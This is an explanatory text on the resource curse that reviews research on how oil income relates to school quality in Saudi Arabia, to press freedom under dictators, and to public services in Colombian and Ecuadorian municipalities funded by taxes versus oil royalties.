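Farzanegan and Thum's spending figures cover up to 104 countries and average the years from 2006 to 2015. The slides for a talk on the research, *More Oil, Less Education Quality?* (2017), show that an oil share of GDP ten percentage points higher was associated with about 8 to 17% more spending per primary pupil. The difference for secondary pupils was about 22 to 27% in the comparisons with more controls. But the secondary result is fragile. It was close to zero when they controlled only for income,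 and became significant only after they added a measure of institutional quality, which also removed ten countries from the sample. If oil weakens institutions, controlling for their quality hides some of the harm oil does.

Farzanegan and Thum measured school quality with an index by the economist Nicolai Kaarsen, who used TIMSS scores to estimate how much pupils learn in a year of school compared with pupils in the United States. Singapore scored 1.363 and Yemen 0.25, so a year of school in Yemen taught about as much as three months in the United States. Kaarsen had already singled out Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman as countries with high output per worker and poor schools. Across more than 70 countries, Farzanegan and Thum found that greater dependence on oil was associated with lower school quality, even after controlling for spending per pupil, class sizes, youth unemployment and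 institutions.

The index gives each country a single score, so it cannot show whether schools got worse as oil income rose. The study therefore also tracked business executives' yearly ratings of their countries' schools. When oil's share of GDP rose by ten percentage points, the rating fell by only about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Like other measures of resource dependence, oil's share of GDP is biased, because bad schools can raise it.

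### How a promised job weakens the reason to study

Farzanegan and Thum suggested several causes but did not test them separately. The most important one for Saudi Arabia is the state payroll. Across the Gulf, more than 60% of working citizens had public jobs, and in Kuwait and Qatar close to 90% did.

Oil revenue allowed the Saudi government to offer citizens jobs with better pay, shorter hours and more security than private firms offered. Private firms instead hired foreigners, who accepted lower wages and could not easily change jobs. Young Saudis therefore had good reason to wait for a government job, which usually required a diploma. If recruiters looked only at the diploma and not at what applicants could do, pupils had little to gain from learning more than they needed to pass.

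Suppose a state job pays 10,000 riyals a month. A graduate who does not get one earns 7,000 in a private firm if he learned something useful, and 5,000 if he did not. The table shows a graduate's expected pay under different ways of filling state posts.

| How graduates get state jobs | Expected pay without skills | Expected pay with skills | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% get one, regardless of skill | 8,000 | 8,800 | 800 |
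| 20% get one, regardless of skill | 6,000 | 7,600 | 1,600 |
| 80% of the skilled and 40% of the unskilled get one | 7,000 | 9,400 | 2,400 |

Cutting the number of state jobs doubles the gain from learning, while choosing applicants by ability triples it, even though plenty of state jobs remain. Hiring people without testing what they know therefore does more harm than having a large payroll.

In *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats*, his history of the Saudi state, the political scientist Steffen Hertog described how this payroll grew. During the oil boom, princes built up separate ministries and agencies as personal fiefs. Jobs in them became a way to share oil money with ordinary Saudis, and later reformers found the jobs very hard to take back. Government pay still makes up about 584 billion of the 1,313 billion riyals in the 2026 budget, according to KPMG's *Saudi Arabia budget report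 2026*. That pay, which includes teachers' salaries, is nearly three times the education budget.

State jobs also share rents unevenly, because citizens who don't get one miss most of the benefit. Hertog has argued that Gulf governments should instead pay cash to citizens outside the state payroll. In the example, if the government replaced all its posts with an equal payment to everyone, learning would raise a graduate's income by the full 2,000 riyals a month. Sharing oil money need not discourage study if people receive it whether or not they hold a diploma or a job.

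The state payroll cannot fully explain Saudi results. Jordan has almost no oil and scored about the same. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar also give many citizens state jobs but scored higher, although their averages include many children of foreign professionals. The comparison with those two countries also weakens another explanation Farzanegan and Thum proposed, that foreign teachers on short contracts have little reason to improve a school. Around 2010, foreign Arabs made up about 90% of teachers in boys' public schools in the Emirates. Pupils in Saudi public schools do no better, although most of their teachers are Saudi.

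The difference between boys and girls fits the payroll explanation somewhat better. الغزال reported that Saudi girls scored 422 in science and boys 405, while OECD countries had almost no gap. Young men could join the army, the police or a ministry with modest qualifications. For most of the period, few careers were open to women apart from teaching and medicine, so good marks mattered more to them. But girls in Jordan have also outscored boys by a wide margin in science, so the gap may have causes that Arab countries share.

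### When the state wants workers

In 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, launched Vision 2030, a plan to reduce Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil. It aimed to move Saudis into private jobs and to raise women's participation in the workforce from 22% to 30%. In 2018 the government allowed women to drive and introduced a 5% value-added tax, which it raised to 15% in 2020.

The new tax gives the treasury only a modest reason to pay for schooling. VAT at 15% takes at most about 13% of income, since 15 of every 115 riyals people spend go to the tax. At that rate, the government in the earlier schooling example would get back about half of what it spent on a year of school, compared with almost nothing before 2018.

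The larger saving comes from the payroll. If a citizen takes a private job at 7,000 riyals a month instead of a state post at 10,000, the government saves 10,000 in pay, while VAT on the private wage brings in at most about 900. The state's total pay bill is larger than its tax revenue, which KPMG puts at 412 billion riyals in the 2026 budget. A government that feels obliged to support its citizens therefore has a financial reason to make them employable, provided that other employers will hire them. Economists who count only the tax that educated citizens pay will miss this motive.

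Women's employment changed fastest. Their participation in the workforce passed the 30% target by the end of 2020, ten years early. Women had been finishing school and university in large numbers for years, and employers could use their skills once the government removed legal barriers, so the increase owed little to better teaching. A state can therefore leave much of its investment in education unused, then start using it within a few years when it wants to.

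Private hiring is harder to judge. Since 2011, a programme called Nitaqat has penalised firms that employ too few Saudis. A quota can give young people useful experience, but it can also repeat the problem with state jobs, because the firm needs to employ a Saudi and may not care about his skills. In the Emirates, a study that Farzanegan and Thum cite estimated that over 80% of citizens employed in the private sector were "ghost employees", who were paid without working. That figure does not apply to Saudi Arabia, but it shows why the number of citizens in private jobs is a poor measure of whether firms want what schools teach. The employment rate of recent trainees is a little more informative. It was 59.1% for graduates of Saudi technical and vocational courses, according to a report on the 2027 budget in the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية), *ثلث ميزانية السعودية 2027 للصحة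 والتعليم.. ماذا ينتظر المواطن؟* (2026).

The government has also tried to improve teaching. Schools have taught English from the first grade since 2021. Arab News' *Major Saudi education reforms include variable hours for teachers* (2026) reported that, for the school year that began in 2026, the education ministry banned teachers from teaching outside their specialism and promoted more than 37,000 staff. The ministry also plans to give teachers an AI assistant for preparing lessons. The 2026 measures came too late to affect the 2025 tests. Earlier reforms may have contributed to the gain in science, but mathematics scores barely changed over the same three years, which would be surprising if teaching had improved in every subject.

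### Taxes without a vote

If Beblawi was right that untaxed citizens demand little say in government, taxing them should lead them to demand more. Saudis have paid VAT since 2018 but have gained no new power over how the government spends it. The king appoints the national consultative council, and the last municipal elections took place in 2015. The government tightly controls the press, so the absence of open complaint does not prove that people are content.

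The tax may also be a weak test of the theory. Shoppers notice VAT less than they would a deduction from their wages, and foreigners, who make up about two-fifths of the population and have no political rights, pay it too. The finance ministry expected oil to still supply 590 billion of roughly 1,090 billion riyals of revenue in 2025, according to Argaam, so the government can afford to lose some tax revenue to avoid unrest.

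The Saudi government has answered discontent with money. In January 2018, days after VAT began and fuel prices rose, King Salman compensated state employees with an extra 1,000 riyals a month. In May 2020, after the oil price collapsed, the government cancelled the allowance and announced that VAT would triple within two months. No elected body voted on the 2018 or 2020 decisions.

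## Press freedom in oil-rich dictatorships

When Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, he could hardly reform its inefficient bureaucracy without letting people speak more freely about it. But free speech threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Eugene Methvin called this "Gorbachev's dilemma" in the *National Review* in 1987. Gorbachev stressed modernisation at first, and adopted glasnost, or openness, on a large scale only in 1987. By then the price of oil, the country's main export, had fallen sharply. The rest of the economy had to perform better, and newspapers could expose the officials who were holding it back.

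In *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007) argued that the more a dictator earns from oil, the less willing he is to risk a free press. They suggested that this helps explain why Gorbachev loosened censorship after the oil price fell in 1986. The Soviet case cannot establish this by itself, because the Chernobyl nuclear disaster happened the same year. Soviet officials took two days to acknowledge the disaster, by which time Western media had spread the news, so Gorbachev had another reason to want better information.

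### What newspapers tell a ruler

The model has one ruler, many officials and many citizens. The ruler chooses a policy, and each official carries out a small part of it. A part succeeds only if the policy was right and the official worked hard. The ruler can see how the whole economy performs but not how hard each official worked, so he does not know whom to reward or punish.

A secret service could tell the ruler which officials have failed. It reports only to him, but an official who has failed can bribe it to hide the evidence, and preventing such bribes costs the ruler extra money. Newspapers are harder to bribe because there are many of them competing, and an official would have to silence them all.

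Some dictators have tried to get the same benefit by setting up several security services to spy on one another. This makes bribery harder, but it is expensive and slow, and secrets are more likely to leak. Egorov and colleagues cite Macías in Equatorial Guinea, Mobutu in Zaire and Idi Amin in Uganda as examples. Macías had no oil income, so dictators without oil can also have reason to close newspapers.

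Newspapers that inform a ruler also inform the public, which can threaten his hold on power. In the model, a ruler is either competent or inept, and citizens do not know which. A competent ruler always picks the right policy, while an inept one sometimes picks the wrong one. A citizen whose income falls cannot tell whether the cause is bad policy or bad luck, and nobody wants to rebel alone. If a newspaper reports that the policy has failed, every citizen learns that the ruler is inept and that all the others know it too. Citizens can then act together, and in the model they always remove him.

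Censorship does not make a ruler completely safe, because citizens still learn the truth some of the time. Egorov and colleagues treated the chance that citizens learn it as a measure of how democratic a country's other institutions are. If people will probably find out anyway, through elections or open debate, a ruler gains little by censoring the press.

Censorship can endanger a dictator by leaving him ignorant of public opinion. In December 1989, after days of unrest in Timișoara, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had public support. The crowd turned against him, and a firing squad executed him within days. A free press might have warned him, though it might also have brought him down sooner.

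### How oil changes the calculation

Oil makes holding office more valuable, so a ruler has more to lose. Suppose that a free press brings him gains worth 15 from better officials, but makes him 10 percentage points more likely to lose office. If office gives him rents of 100, the extra risk costs him 10 on average, and the press is worth having. If it gives him rents of 300, the same risk costs him 30, and he is better off with censorship. A free press benefits him only if

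gain from better officials > added risk of losing office × rents he would lose.

In this example the two sides are equal at rents of 150. In a more democratic country, where censorship reduces the risk by only 1 point, they would be equal at 1,500, so even very large rents might not lead to censorship.

Good officials are worth just as much to the oil-rich ruler in this example, but in practice they may be worth less. *Exploring Variation in Informational Freedom Among Autocracies* (Louie 2023) points out that Dutch disease can leave a government with little to tax except the resource, so governing the rest of the economy well matters less. If the gain from better officials fell from 15 to 5, the ruler would prefer censorship whenever his rents were above 50.

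A better secret service would also make newspapers less useful to the ruler. If loyal agents could bring him gains of 9 without any added risk, he would prefer a free press only if his rents were below 60. AI systems that monitored officials might one day substitute for a free press in the same way.

### The evidence from changes over time

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin published a revised version in 2009 as *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. It used data on more than 100 countries from 1992 to 2007. It took press freedom scores from Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, and measured oil wealth mainly by BP's figures for proven reserves. These count only the oil that companies expect to extract profitably under current conditions, so they can grow with higher prices as well as new discoveries.

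Like Cockx and Francken's regional study, it used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at different times. A long history of censorship, such as Russia's, therefore could not produce the result. It also controlled for worldwide changes from year to year and for each country's income, population, government spending and level of democracy.

When a country's oil reserves rose by 10%, its press freedom score fell by about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. That effect is small, but by the same estimate, press freedom would fall by about 2 points if reserves doubled and by about 7 if they grew tenfold. The effect was strongest in the least democratic countries and absent in mature democracies, as the model predicts.

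Press freedom declined in Russia and Venezuela, both major oil exporters. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, Russia's main independent television channel, and the country's press freedom scores fell as the oil price rose over the following years. In 2007 Hugo Chávez's government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a channel that had supported the opposition. Norway also became a major oil exporter, but its press stayed free. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and its voters could remove a government whether or not newspapers reported its failures.

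Even in Russia, the state did not silence every newspaper. In *Profit Is Good*, an article in The Moscow Times, Sonin wrote that whenever he complained about declining press freedom, a reader would ask how he could write so freely in *Vedomosti*, a Russian business daily. One possible answer is that a newspaper read mainly by business people and officials can inform a ruler without informing most of the public.

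Oil is not the only explanation for what happened to the press in Russia. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* warns that the resource curse deserves particular scrutiny there because it seems to fit so well. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* found that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in resource income have only a minor effect on the political system. Oil could still have affected the press, but Vladimir Putin came to power just as oil prices began to recover, so it is hard to tell his influence from that of oil.

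### Buying off the public

A simpler theory is that oil-rich rulers pay people to put up with censorship. Citizens want a free press for its own sake, and a ruler with no money has to allow one or face a revolt. A ruler with oil can offer citizens jobs and subsidies instead, much as Beblawi described in the Gulf. If the theory is correct, any other income that a ruler can hand out should harm the press as much as oil does.

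Egorov and colleagues tested this by controlling for GDP per person, the government's share of the economy and inequality, which together indicate how much a ruler can redistribute. Oil still had about the same effect on the press. They also found that bureaucracies performed better when the media became freer. This is consistent with newspapers keeping officials in check, although a reforming government might improve both at once.

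The controls may miss some of what a ruler hands out. Niyazov kept most of Turkmenistan's gas money outside the official budget, and Ross (2015) notes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that governments often conceal or misreport their resource revenues. An oil-rich ruler may therefore be buying more loyalty than official spending figures show.

Foreign aid, like oil, gives a ruler money that he does not have to raise in taxes, but Louie found no convincing evidence that aid reduces press freedom. Among all the countries that received aid, those that received more had freer media, but the difference was negligible and only weakly significant. This counts against the theory that rulers simply buy people off. It also fits poorly with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, which treats oil and aid as the same kind of income.

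But the aid result is a problem for Egorov, Guriev and Sonin too, since a ruler who loses office also loses the aid. Louie's explanation is that donors can cut aid suddenly, so a sensible ruler keeps his officials working well in case he needs taxes later. Oil prices can also collapse, as they did under Gorbachev, but the oil stays in the ground and can bring in money again. A simpler possibility is that donors give more to governments that tolerate newspapers, or demand tolerance as a condition of aid.

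### Later tests and objections

Louie's study, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, also repeated the original analysis with Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's data. It measured oil by production rather than reserves, because the historical figures for production had changed less since 2009. With the original data, 10% more oil production lowered press freedom by 0.14 points. With revised data for the same years, the effect fell by half to 0.07 points but was still statistically significant. In the less democratic half of countries, the revisions reduced the estimate less, from 0.11 to 0.09.

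The result also held in later years. Louie extended the data to 2017, when Freedom House stopped publishing the index, and sorted countries by how democratic they were in each year, not just in 1992.

When oil production rose by 10%, press freedom in the less democratic countries fell by 0.24 points in the period from 1992 to 2007 and by 0.20 points from 2008 to 2017. The effect persisted in the second period even though social media had spread widely, so social media does not seem to have made newspapers and television irrelevant to dictators. In the more democratic group, the effects were much smaller, at 0.05 and 0.06, but still significant. Louie's group included some less firmly democratic countries, which may explain why it showed an effect when mature democracies were found to have none.

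The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. Some of the oil data are also poor. Louie had to leave Venezuela out of the direct comparison of old and new data for 2002 to 2007, the years in which it is supposed to illustrate the theory, because the published figures for its oil production had changed so much.

Other resources seem to have a similar effect. Income from coal, minerals and forests was associated with less press freedom in undemocratic countries, even when Louie held oil income constant. However, Louie measured resource income as a share of GDP, which is biased in the same way as other measures of resource dependence. Ross's review found that petroleum was the only resource studies had consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions.

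Ross also criticised oil reserves as a measure, because the data on them are poor and politics affects how much oil a country finds. But bad government usually discourages exploration, so this bias probably makes oil look less harmful to the press than it is.

The theory explains less well what rulers do in a sudden crisis. In its model, a ruler whose rents fall has less reason to censor. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) predicts the opposite for hard times. In that paper's model, a ruler has to convince citizens that he is competent, and he can prevent criticism by censoring it or by co-opting potential critics. When the economy worsens, he may switch from co-opting critics to censoring them. In Turkey, growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49.

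A collapse in the oil price is both a fall in rents and an economic crisis, so the two models can make different predictions. The outcome probably depends on how long the ruler expects the collapse to last. If he thinks he has lost his oil income permanently, he needs capable officials. If he only has to survive a bad year, silencing critics may seem safer. Gorbachev chose openness but lost power in 1991, and other rulers may have learned from that. Venezuela's oil income collapsed after 2014, but its press did not become free.

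### Partial openness in China

China has a huge bureaucracy and gets most of its revenue from an economy based on manufacturing and services, so under the model its leaders have a strong reason to want reports on their officials. Without such reports, the state can be slow to respond to a crisis, as it was to the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. Local authorities first heard of the disease in November 2002, but the state took no real action until at least the end of March 2003. When the World Health Organization issued a global warning on 15 March, the Propaganda Department banned Chinese media from reporting it. Beijing hospitals hid patients or moved them elsewhere when the organisation's staff visited.

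The Communist Party has its own inspectors, but their reports, like those of a secret service, pass through people who may prefer to hide the truth. The party has therefore allowed some independent reporting. In a 2014 model that Louie describes, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen showed how limited investigative journalism can help the party control low-level officials, as long as social tension is not too high. In earlier work, he argued that the party also tolerates small, isolated protests over economic grievances because they reveal where officials have failed.

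Tolerating some criticism works only if the state can separate useful criticism from dangerous criticism. According to Guriev and Treisman, China began in the 1980s to replace the comprehensive control of the Mao era with a system that rewards self-censorship. Loyal media owners get state advertising contracts, and journalists can earn bonuses for avoiding dangerous subjects. A 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that China's online censors mainly blocked posts that could lead to collective action and left much criticism of the government alone.

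Suppose that, in the earlier example, selective censorship kept 12 of the 15 in gains from better officials while adding only 3 percentage points of risk. Even a ruler with rents of 300 would benefit, gaining 12 against an expected loss of 9. So oil alone does not explain why a ruler would silence all reporting on local officials. He must also doubt that he can control where the criticism leads, or care very little about how well officials perform.

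The internet makes information harder to control. Louie argued that online posts are less useful to a ruler than newspaper reports because many are anonymous or false. They are also riskier, because a complaint about one minor official can unexpectedly spread across the country. Dictators therefore have reason to censor the internet whether or not they have oil. Consistent with this, Louie found that undemocratic countries with more resource income had less internet freedom, but the gap was smaller than for newspapers and television.

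A government can depend on its people's work and still give them very little freedom to publish. China is open in some ways, but it had 121 media workers in jail in 2026, more than any other country, according to InPublishing's *RSF releases its 25th World Press Freedom Index* (2026).

### Press freedom rankings in 2026

Reporters Without Borders, a campaigning organisation known by its French initials RSF, ranks 180 countries and territories by press freedom every year. The table gives the latest positions from RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026), where 1 is the freest.

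| Country | Rank in 2026 | Government and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | Democracy with large oil and gas income |
| United States | 64 | Democracy with some oil-rich states |
| Qatar | 75 | Gas-rich monarchy |
| Equatorial Guinea | 94 | Oil-dependent dictatorship |
| Colombia | 102 | Democracy that shares oil royalties with its towns |
| Oman | 127 | Oil-dependent monarchy |
| Venezuela | 159 | Oil exporter under authoritarian rule |
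| Russia | 172 | Oil and gas exporter under authoritarian rule |
| Turkmenistan | 173 | Gas-dependent dictatorship |
| Saudi Arabia | 176 | Oil-dependent monarchy |
| China | 178 | One-party state with a diversified economy |

Norway has ranked first in RSF's press freedom index for ten years in a row (RSF, 2026). Oil-rich countries without real elections are spread over a hundred places in the index, from Qatar down to Saudi Arabia, so oil and dictatorship together do not determine how a ruler treats the press. Russia's position partly reflects its war in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years* (2026).

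RSF scores each country from 0 to 100. As The Communication Initiative explains, the score combines a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets with questionnaire answers from journalists, academics and human rights defenders. It covers political, legal, economic and social conditions as well as journalists' safety. Freedom House, whose index the 2009 study used, relied on analysts who gathered evidence and then compared their scores in regional meetings. Both indices therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, and governments dispute them. India's government rejected the RSF index as "non-transparent" when the country fell to 161st place in 2023, below Afghanistan, as Rajpurohit reported in *Press freedom index* (2023).

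Counting abuses can make a repressive country look better than it is. Equatorial Guinea is a dictatorship that publishes little about its own spending, yet it ranks above Colombia. One likely reason is that it has few independent journalists to attack or arrest, while Colombia has many. Oil money can also raise a country's score directly. In its 2025 report, RSF noted that the richest Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar, did better on its economic indicator.

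A country's rank can also change because other countries' scores do. Oman rose from 134th to 127th between 2025 and 2026, but 100 of the 180 scores fell that year, so its press did not necessarily become freer. A single score also cannot show which subjects journalists may cover. A government that lets newspapers expose a corrupt mayor but jails anyone who criticises the president may rank as low as one that forbids both, even though only the first uses the press to monitor its officials.

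## Tax money and oil money in Colombian towns

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how oil affected their schools. Comparing towns within one country removes many of these differences, because the towns share a constitution, national laws and a currency. In Colombia, many local governments collect property tax and also receive oil royalties. Martínez (2025), in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*, found that extra tax revenue improved education, health and water services more than the same amount in royalties did, even though Colombian law reserved most royalties for those services.

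Colombia has about 1,100 municipalities, with a median population of 13,000. Voters elect a mayor for four years, and the mayor cannot stand for re-election. Transfers from the national government make up 63% of the average municipality's revenue, and local taxes make up 13%. Royalties provide 23% of revenue in municipalities where companies extract or ship oil.

### How the comparison works

Comparing high-tax and low-tax towns would be misleading. Residents who want better schools may both accept higher taxes and press the mayor harder, so the pressure, rather than the taxes, might explain any improvement. Martínez therefore looked for changes in revenue that the towns had not chosen. He described the method and effect sizes most fully in an earlier draft, *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (2016).

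He studied taxes using updates to the land register, which lists every property's official value. A national geography institute reassesses these values for a different group of towns each year. The law requires an update every five years, but towns waited more than 11 years on average. An update raises property tax revenue by about 25%, or 6,000 pesos per person.

Mayors seem to have little control over the timing of updates. For 2011 and 2012, Martínez obtained the institute's priority lists from the start of each year, and 80% of the municipalities that had an update were on them. He also checked whether updates coincided with changes in 30 local conditions, including election results, crime and other taxes. Only one, the number of parties competing for the council, showed a clear link.

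For royalties, he used the world oil price. The government calculates royalties with a fixed formula:

royalty = output × world price × exchange rate × royalty rate.

Colombia supplies less than 1% of the world's oil exports, so its towns cannot influence the price. Martínez multiplied each town's average oil royalties from 2000 to 2004 by the price in each later year. If the price rises by half, a town that used to receive 10,000 pesos per person would be expected to receive an extra 5,000, and a neighbouring town that used to receive 100,000 would be expected to receive an extra 50,000. If royalties pay for better services, services should improve more in the second town. The prediction is based on past output, so a new oil discovery or a change in local security cannot affect it.

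The study covered 969 municipalities from 2005 to 2011. It compared each with itself over time and with others in the same department (Colombia's equivalent of a province) in the same year.

### What equal sums bought

The table shows the draft's estimates for an extra 10,000 pesos per person, which was about $4 in 2004 and about half of what the average municipality collected in property tax. The entry on tax and prosecutions comes from the published version.

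| Outcome | Extra property tax | Extra oil royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in the first nine years of school | 1.4% higher | Almost no change |
| Water quality index | 14% better | About 1% better |
| Number of schools in the municipality | 1.4 more | 0.007 more |
| Chance that the mayor faces disciplinary prosecution | Lower | 1 percentage point higher |

The evidence is weaker for school buildings than for enrolment, because the difference disappeared when Martínez adjusted the number of schools for population.

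After an update to the land register, a municipality was 3 percentage points more likely to provide subsidised health insurance to all its poor residents, which only 15% of municipalities did in 2005. Royalties had no such effect. Neither kind of money reduced infant mortality, which depends on much more than local health services.

Municipalities had to spend at least 75% of their royalties on education, health, water and sanitation until they met national targets, and most oil towns were far from meeting them. Spending records for 2010 and 2011 show that almost 80% of royalties went towards the targets. Mayors could spend most of their property tax revenue on anything they liked, so the rules should have given royalties an advantage over property tax in improving these services.

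But such a rule controls only which service the money goes to. A mayor can obey it and still overpay a contractor or build a school in the wrong place. Martínez looked for signs of this in 1,381 disciplinary cases brought by a national watchdog agency, which can remove local officials and ban them from public office. An extra 10,000 pesos per person in royalties raised a mayor's chance of being found guilty by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 14%, and of being removed by 0.5 points, from 8%.

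The mayor of Yopal, an oil town, paid for spa treatments for city hall workers. Arauca lost $5 million in royalties after officials gave the money to an informal firm to manage and it went bankrupt. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since journalists and investigators may watch rich towns more closely. Closer scrutiny could explain some of the extra prosecutions, but not why services failed to improve.

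### Why tax money did more

Updating the land register to raise more tax improved services in typical oil towns about as much as elsewhere, so their governments could use tax money better than they used oil money. If these governments had simply been less capable, they should have wasted the tax money too.

Royalties also rise and fall with the oil price, while a register update raises revenue for years. A sensible mayor might therefore save a windfall or spend it on a large project that takes years to finish. Each extra peso of tax raised spending by about 1.3 pesos, while an extra peso of royalties raised it by 0.6 pesos the following year. When Martínez counted all the royalties received since 2005, the royalty figure rose to 1.2. He could not rule out that towns spent the two kinds of money at the same rate, and even the larger gap would not explain a tenfold difference in results. Services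 in oil towns also did not catch up over the seven years of the study. Volatility may still have led to poor planning, which these tests would not detect.

Towns spent almost all of their tax and oil money on construction and equipment rather than salaries, so their problem was different from that of Saudi Arabia, where oil paid for a large state payroll.

Armed conflict could also have interfered. When the oil price rose, the FARC, a guerrilla group, became more active in oil towns. But even where the FARC had no presence, the effect of royalties was close to zero.

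Martínez favours the explanation that people watch tax money more closely than oil money, because they either know more or care more about it. Property owners receive a tax bill every year, so they notice when it goes up. They would have to follow oil prices and output to know how much the mayor gained from oil. A mayor can therefore waste a windfall without voters realising that services should have improved.

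People may also feel that tax money is theirs. Martínez cites experiments from 2013 and 2014 by Paler and Martin, in which participants were more willing to pay to punish a misbehaving government when its money came from taxes. This was true even when everyone had the same information. His doctoral thesis, *Essays on the political economy of development*, describes another experiment, in which people took more risks with money they had just received than with money received a month earlier. That finding is only loosely related to public budgets, since the participants were risking their own money.

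Publishing each town's royalties could make mayors more careful if voters lack information, but it may achieve little if voters don't regard the money as theirs. Martínez's data could not separate these two explanations. An extra 10,000 pesos of tax per person raised the chance of a demonstration about public services by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 2.8%, while royalties slightly lowered it. But the estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference between the effects of tax and royalties.

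The ban on re-election means voters cannot vote a bad mayor out, but they can still protest, complain to the watchdog or punish the mayor's party. Oil may also weaken elections. Dube and Carreri, in *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?*, found that when the oil price rose, legislators with links to right-wing paramilitary groups won office more often in Colombia's oil-producing municipalities, and elections became less competitive. Some of the apparent harm from royalties could therefore come from who wins office rather than from how closely voters monitor how the money is spent.

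### Royalties that did raise enrolment

Oil royalties have achieved more under different rules in Ecuador. Under a 1992 law, the country shares them by formula among municipalities in its Amazon region, whether or not a municipality produces oil. *From wells to wealth?* (Acuna, Balza and Gomez-Parra, 2024) found that this money made students more likely to complete primary and secondary school.

According to VoxDev's research summary *How oil royalties have shaped education and labour markets in Ecuador* (2024), municipalities in the region received nearly $7,000 per person on average between 2001 and 2017. Each $1,000 raised the chance of completing primary school by 0.28 percentage points and scores on the school-leaving exam by 0.078 standard deviations. VoxDev reports the gain in secondary completion as both 0.17 percentage points and 30%, which are hard to reconcile, so the direction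 of that effect is clearer than its size. The gains were concentrated among people born after 1995, who had grown up with the royalties. Better roads helped by letting pupils reach larger, better-equipped schools.

Until 2012, fewer than 100 Colombian municipalities received most of the country's oil royalties. A reform that year gave money to every department and most municipalities, with more for poorer places. The number of municipalities receiving no royalties fell from 611 in 2008 to 108 in 2015.

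Ome and Pérez (2022), in *Natural Resource Windfalls in Nonproducing Areas*, used each municipality's 2005 poverty rate to work out its share under the new rules. They combined that share with the oil price and used difference-in-differences to compare municipalities before and after the reform. Enrolment in primary, secondary and high school rose by 2 to 3%, but preschool enrolment did not change. Local drilling jobs could not explain these results because the municipalities had no significant oil industry.

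Test scores barely changed. Ninth-grade Spanish scores rose by 0.04 standard deviations, and eleventh-grade scores fell by 0.03. Some pupils who would otherwise have dropped out may have stayed and lowered the average. The spending also did more to get children into school than to improve lessons. In 2018 only 11% of royalties went to education, and more than half of that paid for school meals, buildings and transport.

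These enrolment gains are less certain than they look. *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (Moreno-Louzada, Figueira and Picchetti, 2025) showed that studies combining a commodity price with local exposure to it tend to understate their uncertainty. In its example of gold mining and homicides in the Amazon, the correct margin of error was about twice the usual one. If the same were true of Ome and Pérez's study, none of the enrolment gains would be statistically significant. Martínez's finding that royalties led to more prosecutions could also be less certain for this reason, but his tax results do not depend on the oil price.

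If the gains are real, several things could explain why royalties worked better in Ecuador and in Colombia after 2012. Martínez measured the effect of swings in the oil price, while Ecuador's pupils benefited from money that arrived throughout their childhood. Colombia's reform also sent money to poor places that had received little before, where a first school bus may matter more than another building in an oil town.

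After 2012, mayors also had to submit each project to a board that included the department's governor and a delegate from the national government. Ome and Pérez cite a 2020 study by Gallego, Maldonado and Trujillo, which found that living conditions improved even in oil-producing municipalities, although most of them received less money than they would have under the old rules. This suggests that outside supervision can partly replace scrutiny by taxpayers.

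The effect on local taxes also suggests that supervision mattered. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025) found in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* that towns that lost royalties under the reform collected more tax, but not enough to make up the loss. Towns that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income did not change. If only the source of the money mattered, replacing taxes with royalties should have made services worse, yet enrolment apparently rose. However, the two studies did not compare exactly the same groups of towns.

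### When families choose work over school

Attendance can be lower in an oil region even if the government has not neglected its schools, because drilling can change what families want. A teenager who can now earn a good wage gives up more by staying in class, however good the school is.

Polanco-Jiménez and Posso (2025), in *Black Gold and Dull Minds*, tried to isolate the effect of families' expectations. They studied the period between the Colombian government's announcement of an oil or gas exploration contract and the start of exploration, which can last two years. They compared schools just inside the boundary of an exploration area with schools just outside it. Dropout fell by 5.8 percentage points in elementary schools but rose by 9.6 points in secondary schools, with the largest increases in the final years.

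The contracts had not yet produced any oil, so new royalties could not have caused the difference. Families who expect to be richer can afford to keep young children in school, while older children may leave to look for work. Gradstein and Ishak found a similar pattern by age in Africa. But the effects are very large for an announcement, and the study is still a draft.

In *The local human capital costs of oil exploitation*, Balza, de los Rios and colleagues (2025) studied how oil drilling affected Colombian students' higher education. They measured each school's exposure by the number of wells and used the oil price and local oil endowments to separate the effect of drilling from other local changes. Drilling did not reduce the number of students who eventually enrolled in higher education, but it led them to start later and made them less likely to choose science, engineering or professional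 degrees. An earlier version of the paper (2021) had reported a fall in enrolment.

Balza and colleagues found that oil had no effect on the quality of secondary schools, which makes government neglect an unlikely explanation. Instead, wages in formal jobs rose, while oil areas offered no extra reward for going to university. Other industries also benefited, so young people could gain from leaving education without working on an oil rig.

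In Ecuador, royalties helped more pupils finish school, but fewer went on to university, partly because the money had created better jobs nearby. *A Blessing or a Curse?* (Mosquera, 2018) found that the country's oil boom in the 1970s had also reduced college completion in the regions it affected most.

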